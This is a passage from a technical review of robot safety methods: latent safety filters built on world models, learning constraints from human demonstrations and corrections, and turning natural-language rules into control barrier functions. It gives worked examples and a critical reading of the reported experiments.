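Nakamura and colleagues compared their filter with SQRL, a method based on constrained Markov decision processes. Both used the same world model and failure classifier, but SQRL's critic estimates the discounted risk of a future violation, much like the safety critics described earlier. The nominal policy was trained with a penalty for toppling blocks. They ran each method 50 times.

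| Filter | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a red block | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter did best on every measure, though the drop from 18 violations to 10 could partly be luck. SQRL's results depended heavily on its threshold, but this is weak evidence that the latent filter is easier to tune, because the comparison includes only one threshold for the latent filter.

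The third test used a real Franka arm and an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,000 recordings of the arm moving at random, 150 of a person picking up the bag safely, and 150 of a person spilling sweets. To get a nominal policy that was reliably unsafe, Nakamura and colleagues trained one on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was secretly sealed. With the bag open, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it. Three of those four spills were a single sweet, whereas the unfiltered policy often emptied about 85% of the bag.

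The filter didn't hinder a good policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without it. It also worked when a person controlled the arm remotely. It blocked a sharp lift by the closed end, slowed a sideways movement, and did not change a lift by the open end. These distinctions would be hard to express as a distance formula, so the bag test is the most persuasive of the three, even with so few runs.

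### Smoother corrections

The bag experiment counted spills, but a robot can avoid those by never lifting the bag. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, measured this directly and developed LatentCBF, which adjusts the nominal action instead of replacing it. An action passes if the robot keeps at least a share $\alpha$ of its current safety value. With $\alpha=0.9$, for example, a value of 0.5 may fall to 0.45 in one step. (A larger $\alpha$ here means more caution, the reverse of its role in the continuous-time condition.)

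Ordinary latent filters give no warning until it is almost too late to stop, because their classifier gives nearly the same score to all safe images. If a classifier for the wheeled robot outputs 1 before a collision and −1 after one, solving the undiscounted equation gives a value of 1 in every state from which the robot can still stop. At 1 m/s, the value is the same at 1.5 metres as at 1.05 metres, although the real margins are 50 cm and 5 cm.

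LatentCBF therefore adds a *gradient penalty* to the classifier's training, which makes the score change gradually between safe and failed images. People still supply only yes-or-no labels. In a simulated car task, the largest jump in the score during a run fell by 86%.

Nakamura and colleagues also prove that the steepness of the safety value is at most a constant times the steepness of the classifier. This shows that a smooth classifier is enough for a smooth value, but it doesn't support their conclusion that one is required. The theorem also assumes that $\gamma$ times the factor by which the distance between nearby states can grow in one step is below 1. At $\gamma=0.99$, this excludes any system where that distance can grow by more than about 1% per step. The experiments are stronger evidence for the penalty than the theorem is.

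LatentCBF's other change is to train on equal shares of data from the cautious backup policy and a task policy. The backup policy rarely takes the actions a task requires, such as dragging the bag, so a critic trained only on its data gives poor estimates for them. While the robot runs, the filter scores up to 7,600 candidate actions in about 10 milliseconds and picks the acceptable one closest to the nominal action.

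On the real bag task, the nominal policy had learned both safe and unsafe ways to lift. The table shows averages over three starting positions, with 20 runs from each.

| Filter | Spilled (fail) | Never lifted the bag (stall) | Lifted safely (success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching to the backup | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF without the gradient penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
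| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter turned every failure into a stall and did not increase the number of successes. LatentCBF doubled the number of successes, mostly by moving the gripper to a safer grasp. It succeeded in every run from the starting position that always led to a spill without a filter. It succeeded in 40% of runs from the position with mixed behaviour and stalled in the rest.

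The gain in smoothness was smaller in simulation. LatentCBF's corrections to the car's steering were 45% smaller than those of a switching filter that used the same smooth value, and about 27% smaller than those of the older switching filter without the penalty.

### A forbidden outcome given as a picture

A latent filter normally has one failure set, fixed before training. To protect a different part of the table, a user would have to label new images and retrain the filter. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo et al., 2025) lets the user supply an image of the unwanted outcome while the robot is in use.

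Another network, the *projector*, extracts the features that matter for the failure, such as the positions of objects, from the current latent state and the latent state of the user's image. The filter then measures how similar these features are. During training, the algorithm picks random images from the recordings, treats each as forbidden, and learns the safety value function for all of them. In use, the user's image determines which value function the filter applies.

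Agrawal and colleagues use *conformal prediction* to decide how similar is too similar. This method sets a threshold from held-out examples. Suppose a person has marked 99 pairs of images as showing the same failure. To recognise at least 90% of future pairs, the method sorts the 99 from most to least similar and sets the threshold at the similarity of the 90th. The 90% guarantee holds if future pairs resemble the examples. It covers the similarity measure but not the learned safety value, so it doesn't guarantee that the robot avoids 90% of failures.

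On the car task, AnySafe kept the car safe for 92.4% of starting states, compared with 90.8% for a filter trained on one fixed obstacle. Without the projector, the rate fell to 83.6%. That version classified 48% of the unsafe states as safe, but its F1 score was still 0.933 because most of the car's states are safe.

In a test where a Franka arm swept small objects with a brush, the objects entered the forbidden area in fewer than 2% of recorded states. The filter also recognised a forbidden area between two training areas, which three separate fixed filters all missed. But it accepts only images like those in the world model's training data. A photograph of water on a laptop, for example, would be of no use if that data included neither water nor laptops. Training the projector also required labels for the objects' positions.

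### Using the safety value in training

*ShieldVLA* uses the learned safety value to train a VLA model and runs the finished policy without a filter. SafeVLA's method combines reward and cost in every state, whereas ShieldVLA's training improves only task reward where the critic rates the policy's action as safe, and only the safety value elsewhere.

The critic's safety scores come from a vision-language model's answers to fixed questions, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is heading towards it. Navigation uses five questions, with weights that add up to 19. For example, answers of 0.8 for proximity (weight 5), 0.5 for heading (weight 4) and zero for the rest give a weighted total of 6. A simple statistical model converts this total into a safety margin, using one label per run that records whether anything unsafe happened.

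Across five simulated tasks, the ShieldVLA paper reports an average safety cost 57% lower than SafeVLA's and a success rate 13 percentage points higher, where success means finishing without any violation. In navigation, SafeVLA succeeds in 59% of runs and ShieldVLA in 68%. The overall success figure matches the paper's results for the individual tasks, but the cost figure is harder to reproduce. Adding up the costs of the five tasks gives a reduction of about 55%, and averaging the five percentage reductions gives about 47%.

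A comparison on a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, helps distinguish the effects of the critic and the new training rule. SafeVLA's cost was 14.6. Using ShieldVLA's critic as an ordinary penalty lowered it to 7.8. The new rule lowered it further to 6.9 and raised success from 33% to 54%. At least on this task, most of the safety improvement came with the critic, while separating reward and safety mainly improved task success.

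New colours sharply raised SafeVLA's violations when it fetched objects, but they raised ShieldVLA's cost only from 5.5 to 6.2, though even 5.5 is high for a single task.

### Failures that the world model cannot represent

Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a latent safety filter can protect only against outcomes its world model can predict. Several experiments support this claim and show different ways a world model can fall short.

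The world model may never have learned the relevant movements. When Nakamura and colleagues trained the car's world model without right turns, the filter erred cautiously by classifying states as unsafe if a right turn was the only escape. On the real arm, the filter worked with Skittles bags in new colours and with a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. With one of them, the filter began to intervene before the spill, but too late to prevent it. The researchers suspect that the encoder recognised the bags as similar, while the transition model had no basis for predicting how they would bend.

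The camera may also not show the danger at all. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a Franka arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. It failed in 17 of 20 trials with an ordinary camera and succeeded in all 20 when an infrared camera was added. The task and method were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the information available to the filter.

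A classifier that used colour images labelled 87% of them correctly, mainly because most showed safe wax, so its accuracy did little to reveal the problem. Kim and colleagues therefore estimated how much each camera reduced uncertainty about the safety label, and found a reduction of 22% for the colour camera and 80% for the infrared one.

In the other experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The colour camera shows a spill once it has happened, so the failure classifier was almost always right, but the camera cannot show whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only world model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model with a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once. Good failure labels are therefore not enough if the latent state lacks the information needed to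 predict the failure.

Safety labels can influence what a world model's latent state contains. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) distinguishes three designs. Developers can train the classifier on a finished world model, include the safety labels in the world model's training, or add a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. A classifier on a finished model cannot recover details that the encoder discarded. The other two designs can preserve those details, but only if the sensors recorded them.

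In unfamiliar scenes, the filter can treat the world model's uncertainty as a hazard. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) observe in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* that a standard latent filter may confidently classify an unfamiliar, risky situation as safe. They add a measure of uncertainty to the latent state, set a limit on it using conformal prediction, and compute the unsafe set over the latent state and the uncertainty together. The filter then steers the robot away from known failures and from situations where the model's predictions are unreliable. They report that the method worked in simulation and on a Franka arm.

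*When World Models Lie* (2026) adjusts the filter's caution while the robot is operating. The filter compares each prediction with what the robot then observes, builds a set of plausible latent states from the recent errors, and uses the lowest safety value in that set. If a stiff M&M's bag bends unexpectedly, the errors should be large and the filter should intervene earlier, provided the errors appear before the sweets start to fall.

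In *To Do or Not to Do*, Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026) keep the robot where the policy's own image encoder recognises the scene, without using a world model. In 120 simulated runs of a lifting task, the success rate rose from 68% to 99% for one policy and from 92% to 100% for another. However, they define safety as reliable task success, so an arm that reliably carried water over a laptop would count as safe.

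These methods would probably not solve the wax problem. The pan looks familiar and the images change as expected while the wax overheats, so the model may show neither high uncertainty nor a large prediction error. Kim and colleagues instead used infrared images during training to teach the world model which visual signs go with heat, then ran the robot with the colour camera alone. For the rice, they made the filter more cautious to allow for its poor predictions. Both changes improved safety but also made the robot more conservative.

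## Learning constraints from human demonstrations and corrections

Latent safety filters need people to label failures, so somebody has to know the rule before the robot can learn it. But people follow many rules they would never think to state. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy et al., 2023) points out that someone who asks a friend to make toast doesn't add that the friend shouldn't break any plates.

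*Inverse constraint learning* infers an unstated constraint from demonstrations that respect it. If a competent demonstrator never takes a route that would have earned more reward, that route is probably forbidden. Behaviour cloning would only copy the detour, whereas inferring the constraint behind it allows the robot to respect the same rule in a different task.

This inference requires knowing which routes would have earned more reward than the demonstrated one, so most methods assume that the reward and the dynamics are known and only the constraint is unknown. Without this assumption, many combinations of reward and constraint fit the same demonstrations, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

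### Ruling out the cheaper routes

The desk is divided into a three-by-three grid, and the arm has to carry the cup from the middle square on the left to the middle square on the right. It moves one square up, down, left or right at a time, and each step adds a one-point penalty. The straight route through the centre takes two steps, but a person guides the arm along the top row, which takes four.

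Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turn this observation into a puzzle with yes-or-no unknowns. Let $O_i$ be 1 if square $i$ is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed. Then

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{demonstrated route}} O_i = 0,\qquad \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{cheaper route}} O_i \ge 1 .$$

The first condition applies to every demonstration, and the second to every lower-cost route the robot could physically have taken. Nine squares allow $2^9=512$ combinations of forbidden squares. The demonstration passes through five squares, which must all be allowed, so 16 combinations remain. The only lower-cost route goes through the centre, so the centre must be forbidden, which leaves 8 combinations. The three squares along the bottom are still undecided, because a route through them would also have taken four steps and the person had no reason to prefer it even if it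 was allowed.

Chou and colleagues give the example of a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped forbidden region, where diagonal moves are allowed. After four demonstrations, 256 combinations of safe and forbidden squares fit if the algorithm uses only the demonstrated routes, and 3 fit if it also uses the routes that score better on the task objective. No further task could separate those three, because no better-scoring route passes through just one of the two squares still in doubt.

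A real robot has infinitely many routes that score better than the demonstrated one, so the algorithm samples them at random. A long route gives little information, since any of its states could be the forbidden one. Chou and colleagues therefore change only a short piece of the demonstration. If moving a single point improves the score, the point's new position must be forbidden. The algorithm then marks each unvisited square as allowed, one at a time, and if no solution remains, that square is certainly forbidden.

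If the robot moves at most 5 cm per step, the algorithm can be certain only about the outermost 5 cm of a forbidden region. Learning that whole layer would be enough to keep out any robot with steps no longer than 5 cm, but the algorithm often can't learn all of it. When the cost is path length, the algorithm learns nothing from a straight stretch of a demonstration, because no shorter path exists.

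The right description of the state can make constraints much easier to learn. In one simulation, a wheeled robot slipped on steep ground, and the algorithm learned which slopes to avoid instead of which places. It recovered the slope limit exactly from a single demonstration.

The grid scales poorly because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (Papadimitriou and Li, 2023) avoids the grid for robots with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. If a small change would have lowered the cost of a demonstrated path, some constraint must have prevented that change, and the direction of the change shows which way the constraint faces. The algorithm fits one linear constraint at a time until another barely improves the fit. In simulation, it found less restrictive constraints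 than a recent alternative, with comparable safety.

### Choosing the likeliest constraint

Chou and colleagues' basic method treats the 8 remaining combinations as equally good. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank them by how likely each would make the demonstrations. They assume a demonstrator who usually, but not always, picks a good route:

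$$P(\xi\mid C)=\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}\quad\text{if route }\xi\text{ obeys constraint }C,\text{ and }0\text{ otherwise.}$$

Here $R$ is the reward and $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all routes that $C$ allows. This is the maximum-entropy model, which *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes as matching the observed behaviour while otherwise staying as random as possible.

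Seven routes on the desk reach the goal in at most four steps without revisiting a square. With a reward of −1 per step, the demonstrated route has the following probabilities.

| Forbidden squares | Routes left | Probability of the demonstrated route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7.5% |
| Bottom middle | 4 | 9.6% |
| Centre | 2 | 50% |
| Centre and bottom middle | 1 | 100% |

A good constraint removes the routes the demonstrator would probably have taken if allowed. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm starts with no constraints and repeatedly adds the one that most raises the likelihood of the demonstrations, so it picks the centre first. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends this method to robots with continuous states.

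If the algorithm continues, it also forbids the bottom middle square (last row of the table), even though nothing suggests that a laptop is there. Likelihood alone favours forbidding everything that the demonstrator didn't do. Researchers therefore look for the smallest constraint that explains the data well, for example by penalising each added restriction.

### Many tasks, one constraint

Kim and colleagues use demonstrations of different tasks to stop the constraint from growing too large. Suppose the same person also carries a cup from the bottom left to the bottom right, straight along the edge of the desk. This shows that the bottom squares are allowed. Only one of the 512 combinations now fits, the one in which just the centre is forbidden.

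For larger problems, Kim and colleagues describe the search as a game with two players. For each of $K$ tasks, the *inner problem* is ordinary constrained policy training with a Lagrange multiplier, using the current guess $\hat c$ at the constraint:

$$\pi_k=\arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi,r_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi,\hat c)\le\delta .$$

The *outer problem* then picks the constraint that costs these new policies as much as possible compared with the demonstrators' policies $\pi_k^E$:

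$$\hat c=\arg\max_{c}\;\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[J(\pi_k,c)-J(\pi_k^E,c)\big].$$

In the full algorithm, the outer problem also uses the policies from earlier rounds. On the desk, the first guess allows everything, so the first policy for the left-to-right task goes through the centre. The outer problem puts a cost there, because the person never goes through the centre. In the next round, the policy goes round the top or the bottom. With only one task, the outer problem would now put a cost on the bottom as well, but with two tasks this gains nothing, because it would also penalise the person's second demonstration.

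For a single task, Kim and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, a policy trained with the learned constraint gets at least as much reward as the demonstrator and violates the true constraint no more often, apart from an error that shrinks towards zero. They don't guarantee that the algorithm finds the true constraint, which would take as many suitably different demonstrators as there are state-action pairs. The desk has up to 36 such pairs, and an arm has far more.

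### Tests on simulated robots

Kim and colleagues tested the single-task version on a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, first with a speed limit and then with a forbidden area. They let the learned constraint depend only on the relevant quantity, speed or position, and it converged to the true constraint. When they added noise to the demonstrator's actions, the algorithm no longer found the exact limits, but the new policy still outperformed the demonstrator and was just as safe.

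The multi-task test was a maze with ten combinations of start and goal. The simulated robot could pass through walls at a cost of 1 per step, so it had to learn where the walls were. A network trained on one task wrongly predicted walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training ten separate networks and combining their outputs didn't help. A single network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze. This is good evidence that training on varied tasks helps, though the demonstrations came from policies trained with the true constraint, not from people.

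*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) compared four methods on five simulated robots and a highway. Each robot must not go too far in the direction where it earns the most reward. The car must stay under 40 m/s in one test and at least 20 metres from other cars in another. The researchers couldn't use human drivers as demonstrators because nobody knows exactly which limits real drivers follow, so there would be nothing to check the learned constraints against. The table gives the share of 100 test runs in which the learned policy broke the true constraint.

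| Method | Half-cheetah | Ant | Pendulum | Walker | Swimmer | Car speed | Car distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned penalty added to the reward | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 42% | 14% | 19% |
| Classifier with constrained training | 47% | 0% | 58% | 0% | 84% | 33% | 33% |
| Maximum likelihood | 40% | 0% | 73% | 19% | 88% | 31% | 41% |
| Range of likely constraints | 0% | 2% | 39% | 7% | 59% | 24% | 31% |

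The last method, Liu and colleagues' own, estimates a probability distribution over constraints instead of a single constraint, which makes the policy more careful where the data are thin. It did best on safety and reward combined, but it still broke the distance rule in almost a third of runs. The learned penalty looks safer on the highway, but it made the car drive so badly that its reward fell far below the other methods'. None of these violation rates would be acceptable on a road, even though the rules were simple limits on one number.

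### What the demonstrations actually reveal

Inverse constraint learning generally finds a set larger than the failure set, although the maze experiment seems to show that it finds the failure set itself, in that case the walls. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove the general result in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*. The argument has four steps.

1. A good demonstrator never enters the failure set. The driver of the wheeled robot never hits the wall.
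2. From any state in the unsafe set, such as 0.8 metres from the wall at 1 m/s, failure is certain.
3. The demonstrator therefore never enters the unsafe set either. Anyone who did would also enter the failure set, which the first step rules out.
4. A policy trained without the constraint does enter the unsafe set. When the algorithm compares this policy with the demonstrator, it finds the whole unsafe set missing from the demonstrations, not only the collisions.

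The third step leads to the lemma that the best policies under the rule "avoid the failure set" are exactly the best policies under the rule "avoid the unsafe set". A policy that never fails never enters a state from which failure is certain, so any policy that obeys the first rule also obeys the second. The converse holds because the unsafe set includes the failure set. The two rules therefore permit the same policies, and since the objective is also the same, so are the best policies. Even unlimited demonstrations of optimal driving can't show which of the two rules the driver had in mind.

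The theorem goes further and says which set the algorithm returns. Let $\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)$ and $\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)$ be how often the unconstrained policy and the demonstrator visit state $s$. The best possible classifier between them is

$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)} .$$

Suppose the learner and the demonstrator each spend 1% of their time near 1.5 metres and 1 m/s. The score there is $\log 1=0$. Near 0.8 metres and 1 m/s, the learner also spends 1% of its time but the demonstrator spends none, so the score is infinite. The unsafe set is exactly the set of states with an infinite score.

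This holds only if the algorithm solves each training problem perfectly, its classifier can represent any function, and the visiting frequencies are exact. Both the learner and the demonstrator must also behave randomly enough to visit every state their constraints allow. Qadri and colleagues call their assumptions fairly mild, but acknowledge that demonstrators rarely cover the whole safe region and that using different tasks helps. If careful human drivers always start braking 2 metres from the wall, for example, nobody demonstrates full speed at 1.5 metres, and the algorithm will forbid that state along with the truly unsafe ones.

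Qadri and colleagues checked the theorem on two simulated cars that had to avoid a round obstacle while a disturbance pushed them. The agile car can reverse faster than the disturbance can push it, so its unsafe set is hardly larger than the obstacle. The other car can barely reverse. They used demonstrations from about 200 tasks for each car and computed the exact unsafe sets on a grid of 8 million points for comparison. The learned sets resembled the exact ones and, as predicted, the less agile car's set was larger. They attribute the visible mismatches to gaps in the demonstrations. Their accuracy scores are harder to interpret because the caption describes them as a comparison with the failure set.

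Researchers may have overlooked the distinction between the unsafe set and the failure set because they often test on agile robots. The two sets are the same for a robot that can stop instantly.

### Moving a learned boundary to another robot

The unsafe set is useful for the robot that produced the demonstrations, because a safety filter needs this set and would otherwise have to compute it. But the set depends on the robot's brakes, so it may not be correct for a robot with different ones.

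Suppose people demonstrate with the wheeled robot that brakes at 0.5 m/s², and the algorithm learns the exact boundary. At 1 m/s, the boundary is 1 metre from the wall. An engineer then copies this boundary to a robot that brakes at only 0.25 m/s² and so needs 2 metres to stop from the same speed. If a filter starts braking only when the robot is 1 metre from the wall, the robot hits the wall at about 0.71 m/s.

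The boundary is too small only if the engineer reuses it unchanged. The engineer could instead treat it as a new failure set and compute which states the weaker robot must avoid to stay out of it. At 1 m/s, this gives a distance of 2 metres, the same as for the wall itself. If the first robot's unsafe set lies inside the weaker robot's, as Qadri and colleagues assume, then a weaker robot that stays out of its own unsafe set also stays out of the first robot's, so obeying both constraints doesn't restrict it further. Their argument therefore doesn't establish their claim that this approach makes the weaker robot too cautious if the first robot was itself only moderately agile.

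No such calculation helps a robot with better brakes. At 2 m/s², it could stop from 1 m/s in 0.25 metres, but the learned boundary still keeps it 1 metre away, as if its brakes were a quarter as strong. In a cramped kitchen, that distance could make many tasks impossible.

Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations on several robots and forbidding only the states that every robot's demonstrators avoided. With the three robots here, the boundary at 1 m/s would move to 0.25 metres from the wall, and an even more agile robot would bring it closer.

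They also suggest learning the constraint from features that don't depend on the dynamics. If the wheeled robot's constraint can depend on distance but not speed, the learned boundary ends up at the wall itself, because drivers visit every distance at some speed. Kim and colleagues' position constraints also left out speed, which probably helped recover the true walls. But the designer has to know in advance that the rule concerns only position.

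### Stops, takeovers and other signals

People can also correct a robot while it works, or judge what it has done. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists 18 lines of work in its overview. One estimates constraints from preferences, and none uses corrections as its main signal.

A person who presses the stop button as the arm approaches the centre of the desk indicates that at least one square ahead is forbidden. Chou and colleagues' method draws the same conclusion from a more efficient route that the demonstrator didn't take, but learning from stops doesn't require knowing the reward or assuming that the demonstrator is efficient. The algorithm does need to allow for the person's reaction time and nervousness. If someone with a reaction time of half a second presses stop when the wheeled robot is 1.6 metres from the wall and moving at 1 m/s, they decided to stop it at 2.1 metres, more than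 twice the distance it needs to brake. The person also has to keep watching, because the algorithm may treat the absence of a stop as approval.

When a person takes over from the robot, they also give a short demonstration of recovery, which careful demonstrators rarely provide. Vidal and colleagues could have recorded such data with their joystick. The person must be skilled enough to rescue the robot and must let it get into difficulty first.

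A person can also correct the arm by pushing it aside while it is moving. The robot can compare its planned path with the corrected path from the same moment, which narrows the constraint's likely location to a small region. The push indicates which way to go but not how far the forbidden region extends, and the person may have pushed for a reason unrelated to safety, such as the arm blocking their light. Pushing also takes some physical effort, and the person has to stand within reach of a moving arm whose constraints are still incomplete.

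Labelling failures such as spills and collisions avoids the ambiguity in Qadri and colleagues' theorem, because the labels mark the failure set directly. Each robot can then compute an unsafe set for its own brakes, which at 1 m/s extends 2 metres, 1 metre or 0.25 metres. Labels therefore seem the best choice when several different robots must follow one rule. However, somebody has to simulate the failures or cause them, as with the bag of sweets.

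Safety preferences are the easiest feedback for people to give. Someone watches two recordings and picks the safer one, which takes a few seconds and no skill in operating robots. But a preference only ranks the two options. If a person prefers the route along the top to the one along the bottom, the bottom route may be forbidden or just slightly worse, and both may be unacceptable. A direct question is more informative. After the first demonstration on the desk, 8 combinations remained, and three answers to "May the cup pass over this square?" would identify the right one.

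### Mistakes, habits and places nobody went

Demonstrators make two kinds of mistake, the first of which is breaking the rule. Scobee and Sastry's method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration obeys it, so if one person in a hundred carries the cup over the laptop, the algorithm can no longer forbid the centre square. Methods with softer constraints lose accuracy more gradually. Liu and colleagues' benchmark includes tests in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations contain violations, and all four methods got worse as the share rose. The softer form of maximum likelihood held up best, but its performance still dropped significantly at 80%.

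The second kind of mistake is to take a needlessly long route, which can lead the algorithm to infer a rule that doesn't exist. Chou and colleagues allow for this by assuming that a demonstration's cost is at most $1+\delta$ times that of the best permitted route. The algorithm then treats a route as forbidden only if its cost is below the demonstration's cost divided by $1+\delta$. The person at the desk took four steps. If $\delta$ is 0.5, the limit is about 2.7 steps, so the two-step route still counts as forbidden. If $\delta$ is 1, the limit is 2 steps, so the two-step route is no longer below it and the algorithm learns nothing.

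They also tested a probabilistic version on demonstrations from people steering a simulated car around an obstacle. It treated routes that cost less than 90% as much as the demonstrated one as certainly forbidden, and lowered that probability as the cost rose from 90% to 100%. The resulting map of forbidden areas had larger errors than those in any of their other experiments.

Habit is harder to detect than error because it is consistent. Suppose a person carries ten cups, one at a time, along the top of the desk. If the bottom were equally acceptable and the person chose at random each time, the chance of this would be about 0.1%, so a likelihood method will infer with high confidence that the bottom is forbidden. But a person who takes the top route out of habit would make the same ten trips, and more recordings of that person would increase the method's confidence in the constraint.

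Demonstrations by other people, or of tasks that make the habit inconvenient, can help. Another option is Scobee and Sastry's method, which first learned a reward from recordings of people walking through an empty space, then used recordings of people walking round an obstacle to infer the obstacle's location. A tendency to keep to the left would appear in both sets of recordings, so the algorithm could include it in the reward instead of treating it as a constraint. This method requires recordings from before the rule applied, such as the same person carrying cups across the desk without the laptop.

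Some of the states that nobody visited are dangerous, and others were just not on anyone's way. Kim and colleagues discuss a method by Lindner and colleagues that treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe and only lets the robot combine demonstrated behaviours. This doesn't require knowing the reward, but it may leave the robot with very poor options in a new task. Methods that look for the smallest constraint allow a state until there is evidence against it, so they risk allowing dangerous states. For an arm carrying water, the sensible default probably depends on what is at stake. The arm could treat an unvisited patch of empty desk as allowed, but keep away from an unvisited patch with an unfamiliar object on it until somebody answers a question about it.

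## Safety rules given in ordinary language

Telling a robot "don't carry water over the laptop" is much faster than teaching it the same rule through many demonstrations. But the robot then has to find the laptop, work out which positions the sentence forbids, and turn them into a function that a filter can check.

Under a semantic constraint like this one, the arm may carry a dry sponge over the laptop but not a cup of water, even along the same path. The space above the laptop is empty, so a filter that only avoids obstacles would let the cup through.

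### From a labelled map to a barrier function

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built a filter for such rules from a 3D map, a language model and a control barrier function (CBF). (Brunke also led the 2021 review of safe learning.)

First, a depth camera records 50 to 200 images of the scene. A network separates the objects in each image, and a program merges the views into one cloud of 3D points per object. Each object gets the best-matching label from a standard list of categories, so an object that isn't on the list gets the name of something similar.

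Second, the system queries GPT-4o about each object in the scene. Is it unsafe, for example, to hold a cup of water above a laptop? The questions cover 12 spatial relations, including "above", "under" and "around", and the system repeats each one and takes the majority answer. Further questions cover whether the arm needs extra caution near the object and whether it may rotate what it is holding. For the cup and the laptop, the result is

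$$\{(\text{laptop},\ \text{above})\},\qquad \{(\text{laptop},\ \text{caution})\},\qquad \{\text{constrained rotation}\}.$$

Third, the system turns each answer into a limit on the gripper. For "above", it copies the laptop's points, lifts the copy out of the arm's reach, and fits a smooth shape round both sets of points. Suppose this shape is roughly a vertical cylinder with a radius of 25 cm. If $r$ is the gripper's horizontal distance from the centre in metres, the barrier function is

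$$h=\left(\frac{r}{0.25}\right)^2-1,$$

which is negative over the laptop.

"Caution" reduces how fast $h$ may fall. In one demonstration, the ordinary condition was $\dot h\ge-h^2$ and the cautious one was $\dot h\ge-\tfrac14h^2$. With the cylinder above, a gripper 35 cm from the centre could approach at up to 8.2 cm/s under the ordinary condition and 2.1 cm/s under the cautious one.

The rotation rule is weaker because it enters the optimisation as a penalty. The arm can still tilt a full cup if the other limits leave few alternatives, but the penalty makes it less likely that the problem has no solution.

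Finally, 45 times per second, the filter changes the commanded joint velocities as little as possible to satisfy the semantic limits and the usual limits on collisions and joint movement.

Brunke and colleagues checked GPT-4o's answers against more than 50 constraints they had written as correct. When asked for all of a scene's rules in a single prompt, GPT-4o found 78% of the correct ones, but only 29% of the rules it produced were correct. Asking about the rules in separate questions raised these figures to 99% and 60%, so about 40% of the rules were still unnecessary. The researchers also adjusted the prompt until it did well on this data set, so results on new scenes could be worse.

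In the robot tests, a person steered a Franka arm by remote control through three tabletop scenes. In the scene with a cup of water near a laptop and books, the arm broke at least one constraint in 59% of time steps without a filter, and in 42% with a filter that only knew about geometry. With the semantic filter, it broke none in that scene or in any of the filter's 40 runs. However, the researchers counted violations against rules that the system itself had generated. This is good evidence that the CBF kept the gripper out of the forbidden shapes, but it doesn't show that the system chose the right shapes.

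In a small user study, the filter didn't slow people down. They moved a bottle 132 times per hour with it and 120 times without it. The filter also worked with learned policies in a real kitchen, where it stopped the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a spray can on a stove. The scenes stayed still apart from whatever the arm was moving.

### Telling a mobile robot where not to drive

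People may not think of a rule until the robot is already on its way. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that lets people add rules at any time, such as "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape".

A vision-language model finds whatever matches the sentence in the camera image and draws a box round it. The system uses depth measurements to project the box onto the floor, and adds the resulting area $B$ to the failure set:

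$$\hat F_{\text{new}}=\hat F_{\text{old}}\cup B.$$

The system then recomputes the Hamilton-Jacobi value function $V$. It starts from the old $V$ to save time, since a new obstacle usually changes only the values near it. The grid is manageable because this robot's state has just three variables, two for its position on the floor and one for its heading.

In one simulation, an update still took 3 seconds. Suppose somebody sticks tape across the floor in front of the wheeled robot, which is moving at 1 m/s and needs 1 metre to stop. The robot covers 3 metres during the update, so the person has to mention the tape while the robot is at least 4 metres away. In the simulation, Santos and colleagues gave the instruction after 6, 9 or 12 seconds. The robot stayed out of the forbidden area in the first two cases. The 12-second instruction came too late, and the filter could only get the robot out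 as fast as possible.

On a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, the ordinary planner drove straight through the taped area and reached its goal in about 18 seconds. With the language-informed filter, the robot went around the area and took 26 seconds, and the filter was in control 29% of the time. A planner that received the same information about the tape but had no filter ran into an obstacle. Santos and colleagues don't give the number of runs, so these results show that the filter can work but not how reliably.

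The wording of an instruction greatly affected how much area the robot avoided. In a simulated home gym, the robot avoided 0.83 times the true area when told to avoid the "floormat and weights", but 4.04 times the true area, which was most of the room, when told to avoid the "exercise station".

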